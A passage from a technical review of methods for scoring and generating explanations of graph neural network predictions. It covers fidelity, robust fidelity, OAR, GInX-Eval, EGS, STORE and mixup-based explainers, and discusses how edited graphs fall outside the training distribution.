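A mask of 1,300 random edges almost certainly misses part of the ring, and so do the edges outside the mask, so the classifier outputs 0 for both. The random mask therefore gets the same scores as the perfect one. The paper gives the random mask a higher combined score, 2q − 1, but its own definitions lead to a tie. The tie is still a failure, because the score cannot distinguish a perfect explanation from a random one.

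Now suppose the classifier gives graphs below the limit a 1 instead of a 0. Its predictions for ordinary graphs are practically the same as before, but the ring's Fidelity− goes from 1, the worst value, to 0, the best. A mask of 1,000 random edges now gets perfect scores too. The mask is below the limit, so the classifier gives it a 1. Deleting those edges leaves about 1,525 edges and a broken ring, so the label changes to 0.

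### Whether the output on an odd graph counts

A defender of fidelity can reply that a trained GNN is a fixed function. Its output for a bare nitro group is a fact about the GNN, and if the probability falls when we delete the group, then the deletion caused the fall. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this, though they oppose scoring explanations on inputs unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues had argued that we can't tell whether a drop comes from the distribution shift or from the loss of information. Hase and colleagues answer that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model, since training on those inputs would have produced a different model.

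Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but other factors can decide the output on inputs unlike that data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explainer replaces each word with a placeholder. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which never appeared in training. That output comes largely from the model's design, its random starting weights and its training settings. The same problem arises in the ring example. Ordinary graphs give no reason to prefer one classifier over the other, yet the same mask gets opposite values of Fidelity− for the two.

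Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right approach depends on the user's question. They compared two ways of computing Shapley values. One ignores correlations between features and so evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations, while the other fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones. The first was more useful for people refused a loan, because changing the features it ranked highest lowered their predicted risk of default much more. The second found more of the genes, out of 1,000, that affected a simulated drug response.

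The realistic approach can credit features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The realistic version gave importance to body mass index, which was not an input, because it correlates with the inputs. A GNN explanation could likewise credit a carbon ring that the model ignores, because the ring usually appears beside a nitro group that the model uses.

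The loan result is weaker support for fidelity than it seems, because the model was a logistic regression. In such a model, changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on the log odds whatever the other features are, so the response to an unrealistic applicant shows how the model responds to a realistic one. This may not hold for a GNN, because its response to a nitro group can depend on the surrounding atoms, which Fidelity− removes.

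Whether the defender's reply is enough also depends on what the user wants to know. A chemist may want to know whether the GNN would still predict "mutagenic" for a real molecule with another group in place of NO2. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues for evaluating models only on inputs that obey the constraints in their data, which in chemistry include the number of bonds each atom can form. The GNN's output for a molecule with NO2 removed and nothing in its place answers the chemist's question only if the GNN treats the removal like a real substitution, which someone would have to check. But an engineer who wants to know how the GNN handles corrupted files with missing bonds needs the outputs that fidelity uses.

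*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on graphs unlike its training data as "extrapolation, not interpretation". The engineer is interested in the extrapolation itself, but for the chemist it is indirect evidence. One way to test that evidence would be to train several equally accurate GNNs from different random initialisations. If they agree on ordinary molecules but give the same mask very different fidelity scores, the scores depend on differences between the models that don't show up in their predictions on ordinary molecules.

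Plain fidelity is still in use. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), for example, compares explainers by Fidelity+ and Fidelity− at matched sparsity. Matching sparsity controls for the size of the masks, but not for how much the edited graphs differ from the training data.

### A target that uses only ordinary graphs

Zheng and colleagues define a good explanation without editing any graphs. Let Ŷ be the label that the GNN gives to a graph G, and let S be an explanation subgraph. They require

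I(Ŷ; G | S is in G) ≤ ζ

and also require the explanations to have no more than a chosen number of edges on average. The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information, averaged over the subgraphs that the explainer produces. It measures how much the rest of the graph reveals about the GNN's label once we know that the graph contains S. For NO2, it is close to zero if the GNN gives the same label to nearly all molecules with a nitro group. The calculation uses only graphs from the original distribution, so there is no distribution shift.

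The target does have the body-mass-index problem, because it identifies subgraphs that predict the GNN's label, and these may not be the ones the GNN uses. For example, a GNN might respond only to nitro groups. If every molecule with a nitro group also contained some other structure, and no other molecules did, that structure would score as well on the target as the nitro group.

There are usually too many possible graphs to compute this quantity, so researchers need substitutes such as fidelity. Zheng and colleagues call a substitute well-behaved if it always ranks explainers in the same order as the target. They prove that Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− is well-behaved in a restricted setting where the label depends only on whether a fixed pattern is present, edges occur independently, and the classifier is right on every possible graph, including bare fragments. The explainers in the proof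 return either the whole pattern or nothing.

The paper also defines the target for the true label Y, because explaining a classifier is different from explaining its task. For example, a classifier that always outputs the same label needs no explanation subgraph, however complicated the task is. With two labels, an explanation that meets the target for the classifier also meets it for the task, but with ζ replaced by ζ + h(ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate and h(ε) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities ε and 1 − ε. An error rate of 1% adds 0.08 bits. An error rate of 19%, as for one of the mutagenicity GNNs, adds 0.70 bits, and a two-way label carries at most 1 bit. Even a perfect explanation of that GNN could therefore leave much of what makes molecules mutagenic unexplained.

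### Deleting only a few edges

The proposed repair, robust fidelity, keeps the edited graphs closer to the originals. Using p for the label's probability and C for the complement, the scores for one graph are:

Robust Fidelity+ = p(G) − average of p(G without a random share α₁ of S)

Robust Fidelity− = p(G) − average of p(S plus a random share α₂ of C)

α₁ is the share of the explanation that Robust Fidelity+ deletes, and α₂ is the share of the complement that Robust Fidelity− keeps. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, so each score deletes about a tenth of the edges in its part of the graph, and they average over 50 random draws. For a molecule with 31 bonds, 10 of them in the explanation, Robust Fidelity+ deletes one bond on average and Robust Fidelity− deletes about two, while the original scores delete 10 and 21. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original scores. Setting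 α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 deletes nothing, so every mask scores 0.

Small deletions also make the scores less informative. With α₁ at 0.1, 35% of draws delete none of the 10 bonds in the explanation. For the two bonds of a nitro group, 81% of draws delete nothing. When a draw does delete a nitrogen–oxygen bond, the oxygen stays in the graph as a separate atom, so the graph is still not a normal molecule. In an extended abstract of the paper, Zheng and colleagues concede that their method reduces the distribution shift but does not avoid it. Because of the extra draws, the robust scores also took about 4 to 17 times as long to compute in their tests.

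A theoretical argument for the method assumes that the GNN becomes less reliable as a graph moves away from the typical ones. If the nearest typical graph differs by d edges, the GNN agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

(1 / (d + 1))^δ

With δ = 0.5, for instance, the probability is 0.71 at one edge, 0.30 at 10 edges and 0.21 at 21 edges. Zheng and colleagues consider very large graphs, deletions that affect a tiny share of their edges, and a δ that approaches 0. They show that a lower bound on the combined robust score rises as an explainer finds the right motif more often. This does not prove that the score itself rises, so the case for robust fidelity depends mainly on experiments.

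They also looked for the distribution shift directly in BA-2motifs. They trained a separate neural network to compress each graph's table of edges into two numbers, and plotted the results. The motifs alone and the graphs without their motifs formed groups away from the original graphs, while graphs with a tenth of the relevant edges deleted overlapped with the originals. Small deletions therefore keep graphs closer to the originals by this measure, though similarity might be different in the representation used by the GNN being explained.

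For the mutagenicity molecule in the table above, the robust scores only narrowly favour the chemical group. Robust Fidelity+ is 0.092 for the group and 0.056 for the unrelated mask, and Robust Fidelity− is 0.303 and 0.352 respectively. The label's probability therefore falls by about 0.3 even when the group is intact and most other bonds remain. Either small deletions still confuse this GNN or it relies on much more than the group.

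In a clearer example from BA-2motifs, deleting the entire planted motif hardly changed the output (Fidelity+ of −0.012), but deleting a small random part of it gave a Robust Fidelity+ of 0.169. An unrelated mask scored 0.009. A GNN might respond this way if it returned to its default label once the motif was completely gone.

### How well the scores rank damaged explanations

To test the scores on many masks, Zheng and colleagues removed a share β₁ of the planted motif's edges and added a share β₂ of the graph's other edges. Each share was 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and they made ten random masks for every combination. They measured a mask's error by its edit distance from the motif, which is the number of edges to add or remove to recover it.

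They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each score and the edit distance, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. Because larger masks tend to get better fidelity scores, they calculated the correlation separately for each value of β₂ and averaged the results. As the mask gets worse, Fidelity+ should fall and Fidelity− should rise, so their ideal correlations are −1 and 1 respectively. The GNNs were a graph convolutional network (GCN) and a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN).

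| GNN and dataset | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Robust Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, mutagenicity | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
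| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, mutagenicity | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores rank the masks almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. The correlation for the original Fidelity+ has the wrong sign in four, although it does well on BA-2motifs and on mutagenicity with the GIN. These correlations compare averages for six levels of damage, and one swap between neighbouring levels in one of the six rankings would produce a value of −0.990. They are good evidence that robust fidelity can compare explainers over a whole dataset, but much weaker evidence that its score for a single molecule is reliable.

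Earlier results were more favorable to plain deletion. Tan and colleagues found that their combined score for necessity and sufficiency correlated strongly with accuracy against the known answers on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and their nitrobenzene molecules. They compared actual explainers rather than explanations damaged in small steps, and the differences between explainers may have been large enough to show up despite the distribution shift.

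Every fidelity score fails for the GIN on Tree-Grid. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GINs, which were designed for classifying graphs, generalise poorly to nodes in this dataset, but the GIN's test accuracy was 97%, higher than the GCN's 94%. Poor generalisation would also be more likely to scramble the rankings than to reverse them, as happened here. The reversal means that, on average, deleting more of the planted grid made the GIN more confident in the label. It may have learned a cue that becomes stronger when edges are removed, such as having few neighbours. In that case, the fidelity scores could be right about the GIN, and the planted grid would be the wrong standard to judge them by.

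### Whether the GNNs used the planted motifs

A GNN can be accurate without using the whole motif, although Zheng and colleagues consider it safe to infer from their GNNs' accuracy that they used the motifs. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a GNN out of small decision trees to make its learned rules readable. On Tree-Cycles, it relied on nodes with exactly two neighbours. That is nearly enough to identify the rings, since most nodes inside the tree have three neighbours and its leaves have one. On BA-2motifs, it learned to recognise the house and assigned graphs without one to the ring class. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* found that a square or a triangle from the house could be enough for the right prediction on BA-Shapes.

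The correlation test would probably not reveal such a shortcut. Suppose a GNN uses only two of a ring's six edges. Removing a random half of the ring's edges from the mask removes one of those two on average, so the robust score still gets worse as the mask moves away from the full ring, and the correlation can be perfect. But the faithful explanation would be just the two edges, which are at an edit distance of 4 from the full ring, the supposed right answer.

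The assumption can also hide a biased model. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the MixMotif dataset, in which a motif determines the label but the base graph it is attached to can be made to correlate with the label. A GNN trained on the correlated version could use the base graph instead of the motif. PGExplainer still highlighted the motifs, much as it did for a GNN trained without the correlation. If the GNN had learned the shortcut, scoring explanations by their distance from the motif would give PGExplainer a good score for explanations that missed the shortcut.

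*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports fidelity scores but bases its main evaluation on agreement with human annotations, partly because deleting parts of a graph can introduce a distribution shift. Agreement with annotations avoids that problem, but it measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

### Choosing how much to delete

The best values of α₁ and α₂ depend on the GNN and the data. Zheng and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 with the GCN and got the best agreement with the motifs at α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9. On Tree-Cycles, the correlation for Robust Fidelity+ had the wrong sign whenever α₁ was above 0.2. On BA-2motifs the choice matters much less, since deleting the whole explanation still gives a correlation of −0.924.

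A user without planted motifs can't repeat this search, but can delete random edges from labelled graphs at the same rate and check whether the GNN remains accurate. If accuracy drops sharply, the deletions are too large for the scores to be very informative about ordinary graphs. If most draws delete nothing, as with the nitro group, the user needs more draws or a larger α₁. Reporting scores for several settings would also show whether the ranking of explainers depends on the setting.

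A fixed share has another problem, which is that it removes more edges from larger explanations. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, call their earlier method a partial solution for this reason, and because some models are unreliable even after slight changes. Their new method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β. It then limits deletions during scoring to the same share of the whole input:

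α₊ = min(α, β × size of input / size of explanation)

If a molecule has 31 bonds and the explanation contains 20 of them, then with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the score would delete about 10 bonds without the limit. The limit lowers α₊ to 0.155, so the score deletes about three. A similar limit applies to the complement. In this paper, α for the complement is the share removed, so the α₂ of 0.9 used earlier corresponds to 0.1 here.

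Zheng and colleagues tested the new method on images, time series and text by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations. In a test on CIFAR-100 with explanations from Grad-CAM, an image method, the ideal correlation was −1. Plain Fidelity+ scored 0.81 and robust fidelity 0.20, so deleting a random share was not enough. The new method scored −0.60. In several other tests, robust fidelity already ranked the explanations perfectly, and fine-tuning did not improve the ranking.

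## Other ways to keep masks and scores close to the training data

F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the model so that deletions disrupt it less, but a score computed on the copy is evidence about the original only if the two still work in the same way. Other repairs also either adapt the model to the edited graphs or keep the edited graphs closer to what the model was trained on.

### Retraining without the highlighted edges

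The procedure in *GInX-Eval* changes the model. It ranks the edges of every graph by their mask weights, deletes the top 10% from all the training and test graphs, and fine-tunes the GNN on the reduced training graphs for up to 200 passes. It then does the same with the top 20%, 30% and so on. The score for a share t is the error rate of the fine-tuned GNN:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after deleting the top share t

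A higher score means that the remaining edges are less useful for predicting the label. A companion score, EdgeRank, gives more weight to accuracy lost early, when only the highest-ranked edges are missing:

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

One test of the method used synthetic graphs with planted house or grid motifs. Without fine-tuning, the GNN's accuracy fell even when the procedure deleted the irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, deleting those edges did not lower accuracy, but deleting the motifs lowered it sharply after the first 10%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove much of the effect of distribution shift.

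The results on real data are harder to interpret. On a set of about 3,000 mutagenicity molecules, deleting a random half of the edges lowered accuracy only from about 91% to 85%. On every dataset except one, random explanations did about as much damage as the supposedly correct ones. Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and several other methods did less damage than random selection, which the paper takes to mean that they are uninformative. But an accurate mask can also do less damage than random selection. If a molecule contains two groups that each indicate the label, deleting the one that the mask picks out leaves the other intact, while random deletion can break both.

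Retraining can also change which features the GNN uses, so the score may no longer apply to the GNN being explained. Suppose every mutagen in a dataset has both a nitro group and a chlorine atom, no other molecule has either, and the GNN uses only the nitro group. A perfect explainer highlights that group in every mutagen. After the procedure deletes the group, the GNN can learn during fine-tuning to use chlorine instead, and accuracy stays at 100%. The perfect explainer then gets a score of 0, the same as one that highlights useless bonds.

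A high score is better evidence. If fine-tuning cannot restore the accuracy, the deleted edges probably held information that the rest of the graph lacked, and an accurate GNN must have used some of it. But the score describes a whole dataset, not any single mask. Fine-tuning also takes about a minute per deletion level for the mutagenicity molecules, and the paper recommends the method for validating other scores, not for routine use.

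### Changing only the rest of the graph

Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, do not change the GNN. They start from the idea that if an explanation contains what the prediction depends on, it should be hard to change the prediction by editing anything else. They first define an explanation's score as the smallest number of edges that someone would have to add or delete outside it to flip the label. This number is hard to compute, and it may not exist, because there may be no edit outside a very good explanation that flips the label.

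The practical score, OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness, where OOD means out-of-distribution), makes random edits outside the explanation and averages the change in the predicted label's probability, giving less weight to unusual graphs. A separate network, called a variational graph auto-encoder, learns to compress and reconstruct the dataset's graphs. It should reconstruct familiar graphs well and unusual ones badly, so each edited graph gets a weight that falls as its reconstruction error rises.

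For example, suppose a GNN gives a molecule a 0.92 probability of being mutagenic. Three edited versions that keep the explanation get 0.90, 0.86 and 0.20, and the last one has an atom with an impossible number of bonds. The plain average is 0.65, which suggests that the explanation left out something important. If the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the average is 0.81. Weighting helps only if some of the edited graphs are realistic, though, because otherwise the average still includes only unrealistic graphs.

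A simpler version, SimOAR, drops the auto-encoder, which took 93.7% of OAR's running time on one large dataset. It relies instead on making few enough edits to keep the graphs realistic. SimOAR is nearly the same as Robust Fidelity−, which also keeps the explanation and deletes a small random share of the rest of the graph.

Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by each score and compared each ranking with a ranking by recall, the share of the known right answer that an explainer finds. The table gives the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order, which would be about 0.5 by chance. The second row is for the generation-based score described below.

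| Score | BA3 (synthetic) | TR3 (synthetic) | Handwritten digits | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the GNN on the explanation alone | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Generated completions | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The agreement is impressive, but it is with an answer that the GNN may not have used. In their illustration, Fang and colleagues treat the amino group NH2 as the right answer for mutagenicity, although Tan and colleagues had disputed that answer. OAR also measures only sufficiency, so, like Fidelity−, it gives the whole graph a perfect score.

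### Generating a plausible graph around the explanation

Another approach keeps the explanation but generates new surroundings for it. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from TR3, where each graph is a tree with a house, a ring or a crane attached. The GNN correctly classified a graph as containing a house. Given only the house, it assigned that label a probability of 0.21, compared with 0.70 for a less relevant subgraph from the same graph.

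They describe the distribution shift as a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the subgraph and the GNN's output and so distorts the apparent relationship between them. To get around it, they use a method from causal inference called front-door adjustment, which estimates an effect by following it through an intermediate variable. Here the intermediate variable is a completed graph G* that contains the subgraph S:

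P(Y | do(S)) = Σ over G* of P(G* | S) × Σ over S′ of P(Y | G*, S′) P(S′)

The notation do(S) means that we set the subgraph to S instead of observing it, and S′ ranges over the possible subgraphs. Since a GNN's output depends only on the graph it receives, the inner sum should reduce to the output for G*. The score is then the GNN's average prediction over many plausible completions of the explanation.

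A neural network generates the completions. It is trained to reconstruct missing edges, to give graphs of the same class similar representations, and to produce graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. For one movie review, represented as a graph of words, the predicted label had a probability of 0.385 given the explanation alone and an average of 0.913 over 50 completions.

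The new score ranked six explainers in almost the same order as their precision against the known right answers did. The rank correlation was 0.943 on both TR3 and handwritten digits, compared with 0.011 and −0.142 for the score from running the GNN on the explanation alone. The results were much weaker for individual explanations. For GNNExplainer's masks on the digits, the correlation between score and precision rose only from −0.11 to 0.17.

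The completions were also far from perfect. On TR3, the average probability of the correct label was 0.958 for full graphs and 0.438 for the motifs alone. Completing the motifs raised it to 0.603, which recovered less than a third of the drop. On the digits, the six explainers' scores ranged from 10.8% to 12.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing evenly among ten digits. The ranking therefore depended on very small differences, which may be why the score did so badly on the digits when Fang and colleagues tested it with a partly different set of explainers.

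The completions are poor partly because the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. If the explanation is a nitro group, every completion has just three atoms. A generator that could add atoms would have a different problem. In an example from Fang and colleagues, molecules with a chlorine atom usually also have an amino group, so the generator would tend to add an amino group when the explanation is a chlorine atom. If the GNN responds to the amino group, chlorine gets credit for a prediction it doesn't affect.

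### Whether an explanation helps a new model generalise

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses distribution shift, usually a problem when scoring explanations, to test them. It assumes that the true cause of a label keeps predicting it when other properties of the graphs change. A GNN that concentrates on a correct explanation should therefore do better on unfamiliar graphs than an ordinary GNN.

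The procedure reduces each explainer's masks to one representative pattern, the most common connected subgraph among those it highlights. It marks every occurrence of that pattern in the positive training graphs and trains a new GNN with the loss

cross-entropy + λ Σ over v of (a_v × Σ over c of ∇_v log ŷ_c)²

The gradient ∇_v measures how strongly the predicted probability ŷ_c of each label c responds to node v. The value a_v is 1 for nodes outside the pattern and 0 for nodes inside it, so training penalises the GNN for responding to anything else. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage change in performance on shifted data compared with an ordinary GNN:

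EGS = 100% × (guided − ordinary) / ordinary

If guidance raises balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) from 0.70 to 0.74, the EGS is 5.7%. The researchers created the shifts by dividing each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, then training on one part and testing on the others. They trained 11,200 GNNs in total.

The reported scores for the known correct explanations ranged from 0.01% to 10.58% with a graph attention network. These scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best result over the remaining parts of the dataset, and the best of several noisy results tends to be positive even without real improvement. With a different GNN design, the correct explanations led to worse generalisation on two parts of a molecular dataset.

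Many explainers scored exactly zero on a synthetic dataset of graphs with triangles, mainly because of the EGS procedure itself, according to the EGS paper. The representative pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in such graphs. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty had no effect and the guided GNN was the same as an ordinary one.

EGS measures whether an explanation matches what determines the true labels, rather than what the model uses. If a GNN takes the BA-2motifs shortcut described earlier and classifies graphs by their average number of edges, a faithful explanation reveals that shortcut. But a new GNN that used the same shortcut would fail on graphs with a different density, so the faithful explanation would score badly, and one that wrongly highlighted the house would score better. A chemist looking for the structure that makes a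 drug work might want this score, but it would mislead someone auditing a GNN for shortcuts.

The Input×Gradient explainer shows the same contrast. On the mutagenicity data, its EGS was negative for two of the four parts, although Nerini and colleagues had found that it predicted the effects of deleting edges from a GNN's input far better than GNNExplainer did.

### Why fractional edges distort the search

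Better scores don't fix errors an explainer has already made while searching for a mask. Most explainers that learn soft masks run the GNN hundreds of times on graphs with fractional edges, although every edge in its training graphs was either present or absent. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested the effect on BA-2motifs in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2026) by giving all the motif edges one weight and all the other edges another. The GNN was accurate only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, a weight of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 elsewhere led to the wrong label, so the loss would penalise this mask even though it is close to the one an explainer ought to find.

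The gradients can be wrong even when a GNN's predictions are right for every graph whose edges are either fully present or absent. Suppose one GNN's logit for a label is 3a, where a is the weight of an edge, and another's is 10a² − 7a. Both logits are 0 when the edge is absent and 3 when it is present, so training on ordinary graphs can't distinguish the two GNNs. But at a weight of 0.3, the slope is 3 for the first GNN and −1 for the second. Gradient descent would raise the weight for the first and lower it for the second, although the edge supports the label equally in both. The size penalty makes this more likely to matter because it pushes most weights down into the range where the GNN wasn't trained.

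Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, identify a more specific cause. Multiplying a message by a weight below 1 makes it smaller, so a masked GNN works with weaker signals than it did in training. They measure the strength of a layer's messages by their average squared length. If ρ_e is the weight on edge e and η_e is that edge's share of the total, then

masked strength / original strength ≤ 1 − Σ (1 − ρ_e²) η_e

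If edges with a weight of 0.3 carry half of the total and the other edges keep a weight of 1, the strength falls to at most 1 − 0.91 × 0.5, or about 55%. In the experiments, the gap grew from layer to layer and appeared even when the mask was known to be correct. A drop in the prediction may therefore reflect weaker signals as well as missing information.

Their alternative replaces part of each message m with noise:

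√ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here ε is a vector with the same length as m and a random direction. The two parts are perpendicular on average, so the expected squared length is ρ|m|² + (1 − ρ)|m|², which equals |m|² for any ρ. The explainer looks for the smallest amount of restored information that keeps the prediction stable under different draws of noise. It then scores each edge by its contribution as the messages change from pure noise to that point. Across eight benchmarks, it improved average recall by 8.67% over the best competing method.

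The noise has the right size, but its direction may be unlike that of any message the GNN received in training. The method also penalises only decreases in the predicted label's probability so, like GNNExplainer, it does not reward masks for keeping evidence against the prediction.

### Adapting a copy of the GNN to soft masks

Chen, Ni and colleagues keep the fractional weights and train a copy of the GNN to handle them. Their framework, STORE, works with existing explainers. First, an explainer finds a fairly large subgraph in each training graph. STORE then makes a weighted version of each graph, with high random weights on the subgraph and low ones elsewhere, and trains the copy on both the weighted and original graphs. The explainer runs again on the adapted copy, and the process repeats with a smaller subgraph.

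The random weights come from two normal distributions, cut off at 0 and 1. The user chooses the distance between their means, and STORE sets their spread so that an edge outside the subgraph outweighs one inside it only 0.1% of the time. With a distance of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.11 and the means are close to 0.75 and 0.25. Three rounds or fewer were usually enough. On two molecular datasets, accuracy against the known answers fell slightly after the third round, possibly because the subgraphs had become too small to include everything relevant.

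STORE improved the area under the ROC curve in 23 of 25 combinations of explainer and dataset. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer rose only from 0.707 to 0.720, while PGExplainer rose from 0.533 to 0.774. These figures are averages over ten separately trained GNNs, so they are more representative than results for a single GNN. The individual results still varied widely, and PGExplainer's standard deviation on MUTAG was 0.19 even with STORE.

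The gains seem to depend on teaching the copy to rely on the edges that the explainer has already chosen. In a further experiment, the copy trained on weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, without regard to the subgraph. This training should have helped if unfamiliarity with fractional edges were the whole problem, but PGExplainer scored 0.513 on MUTAG, slightly worse than with no adaptation. The same was true on the other two datasets in this test.

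That matters because the user wants an explanation of the original GNN. Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that the original and the copy share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy, each graph has only one correct explanation, and adding more of the graph to that explanation does not change it. A GNN that detects motif A or motif B breaks the second condition whenever a graph contains both.

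Their results give a more practical reason for caution. On MUTAG, the original GNN was often accurate even when the explanation's edges had low weights and the rest had high ones. They suggest that it may have relied on spurious background structure. After adaptation, the copy was accurate over a wider range of weights, including when only the explanation had high weights, and they conclude that it relied more on the explanation. This may make the copy a better model, but if the original relied on the background, a user would not see that in an explanation of the copy. The training loss also uses the dataset's labels instead of the original GNN's predictions, so training pushes the copy to correct the original's mistakes, which a user may want to understand.

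### Mixing the explanation into another graph

Other explainers leave the GNN unchanged and give it a fuller graph during the search. Zhang, Luo and Wei (2023), in *MixupExplainer*, take the explanation from one graph and attach it to the unexplained part of another, chosen at random. If A_b is the second graph's table of edges, and M_a and M_b are the masks for the two graphs, the mixed graph is

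M_mix = M_a + (A_b − M_b)

The explainer adjusts its masks until the GNN gives the mixed graph the first graph's label. For a mutagenic molecule, the mixed graph consists of its nitro group attached to the leftover parts of another molecule. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 35.5% in the area under the ROC curve.

The method assumes that the leftover part of the second graph has no bearing on the first graph's label. Choosing the second graph at random makes the two graphs statistically independent, but the leftover part can still affect the GNN's prediction. If the second molecule's mask, M_b, misses a nitro group, that group ends up in the mixture, and the GNN may predict "mutagenic" whatever the first molecule's explanation contains. This is most likely early in training, when the masks are poor.

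Treating the explanation and the rest of the graph as independent can also make the mixture unrealistic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* that these two parts are seldom independent in real graphs. A nitro group, for example, attaches to some structures much more often than to others. The paper's method, ProxyExplainer, instead generates a stand-in for each graph. One auto-encoder reconstructs the explanation, another produces a varied version of the rest of the same graph, and the method combines the results.

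The inner level of training adjusts the auto-encoders so that the stand-in resembles the original graph. The outer level adjusts the explainer so that the GNN gives the stand-in the original label while the explanation stays small. These two goals can conflict. If the auto-encoders reproduced the original graph perfectly, the GNN would make its original prediction whichever edges the explainer selected, and the explainer would learn only to select fewer edges. The inner level also compares graphs one edge at a time, as if edges occurred independently, so a stand-in can score well and still be chemically invalid.

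The tests of STORE included both methods, so they can be compared on the same GNNs. Each cell shows the area under the ROC curve without STORE, then with it.

| Explainer | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | Benzene | Alkane carbonyl | Fluoride carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.672 → 0.758 | 0.533 → 0.774 | 0.541 → 0.662 | 0.778 → 0.801 | 0.784 → 0.802 |
| MixupExplainer | 0.847 → 0.871 | 0.799 → 0.783 | 0.555 → 0.570 | 0.444 → 0.493 | 0.664 → 0.667 |
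| ProxyExplainer | 0.729 → 0.812 | 0.614 → 0.615 | 0.584 → 0.615 | 0.678 → 0.766 | 0.718 → 0.742 |

Without STORE, both methods did better than PGExplainer on the first three datasets and worse on the last two, where the label depends on a combination of chemical groups. MixupExplainer did worse than chance on alkane carbonyl. Using more realistic graphs during the search therefore doesn't reliably produce masks that match the known answers.

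MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer still use soft masks, so filling in the rest of the graph doesn't remove the problem of fractional edges. *Beyond Soft Masks* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by selecting a subgraph of whole edges and using it to replace part of another graph. *Addressing Structural Distribution Shift in Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) returns to stand-in graphs, constructing them both with and without trained generators. It defines a good explanation as one that preserves the prediction and is as small as possible.

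Among these methods, the ones that query the original GNN need edited or invented graphs, while EGS tests on real graphs but needs a new GNN.

| Method | Purpose | Model it queries | Graphs it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GInX-Eval | Score | Fine-tuned copy | Real graphs without the highlighted edges |
| OAR | Score | Original GNN | Explanation kept, random edits elsewhere, less weight on unusual graphs |
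| SimOAR | Score | Original GNN | Explanation kept, a few random edits elsewhere |
| Deconfounded evaluation | Score | Original GNN | Generated completions of the explanation |
| EGS | Score | New GNN trained to focus on the explanation | Real graphs with shifted properties |
| NICE | Mask | Original GNN | Original graph, with noise in its messages |
| STORE | Mask | Adapted copy | Graphs with fractional edges |
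| MixupExplainer | Mask | Original GNN | Explanation joined to the rest of another graph, with fractional edges |
| ProxyExplainer | Mask | Original GNN | Generated stand-ins, based on a soft mask |
| Hard-Perturbation Mixup Explainer | Mask | Original GNN | Explanation swapped into another graph, with whole edges |
| 2026 stand-in method | Mask | Original GNN | Stand-ins made with and without a trained generator |

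## Masks that signal the answer without showing what the model used

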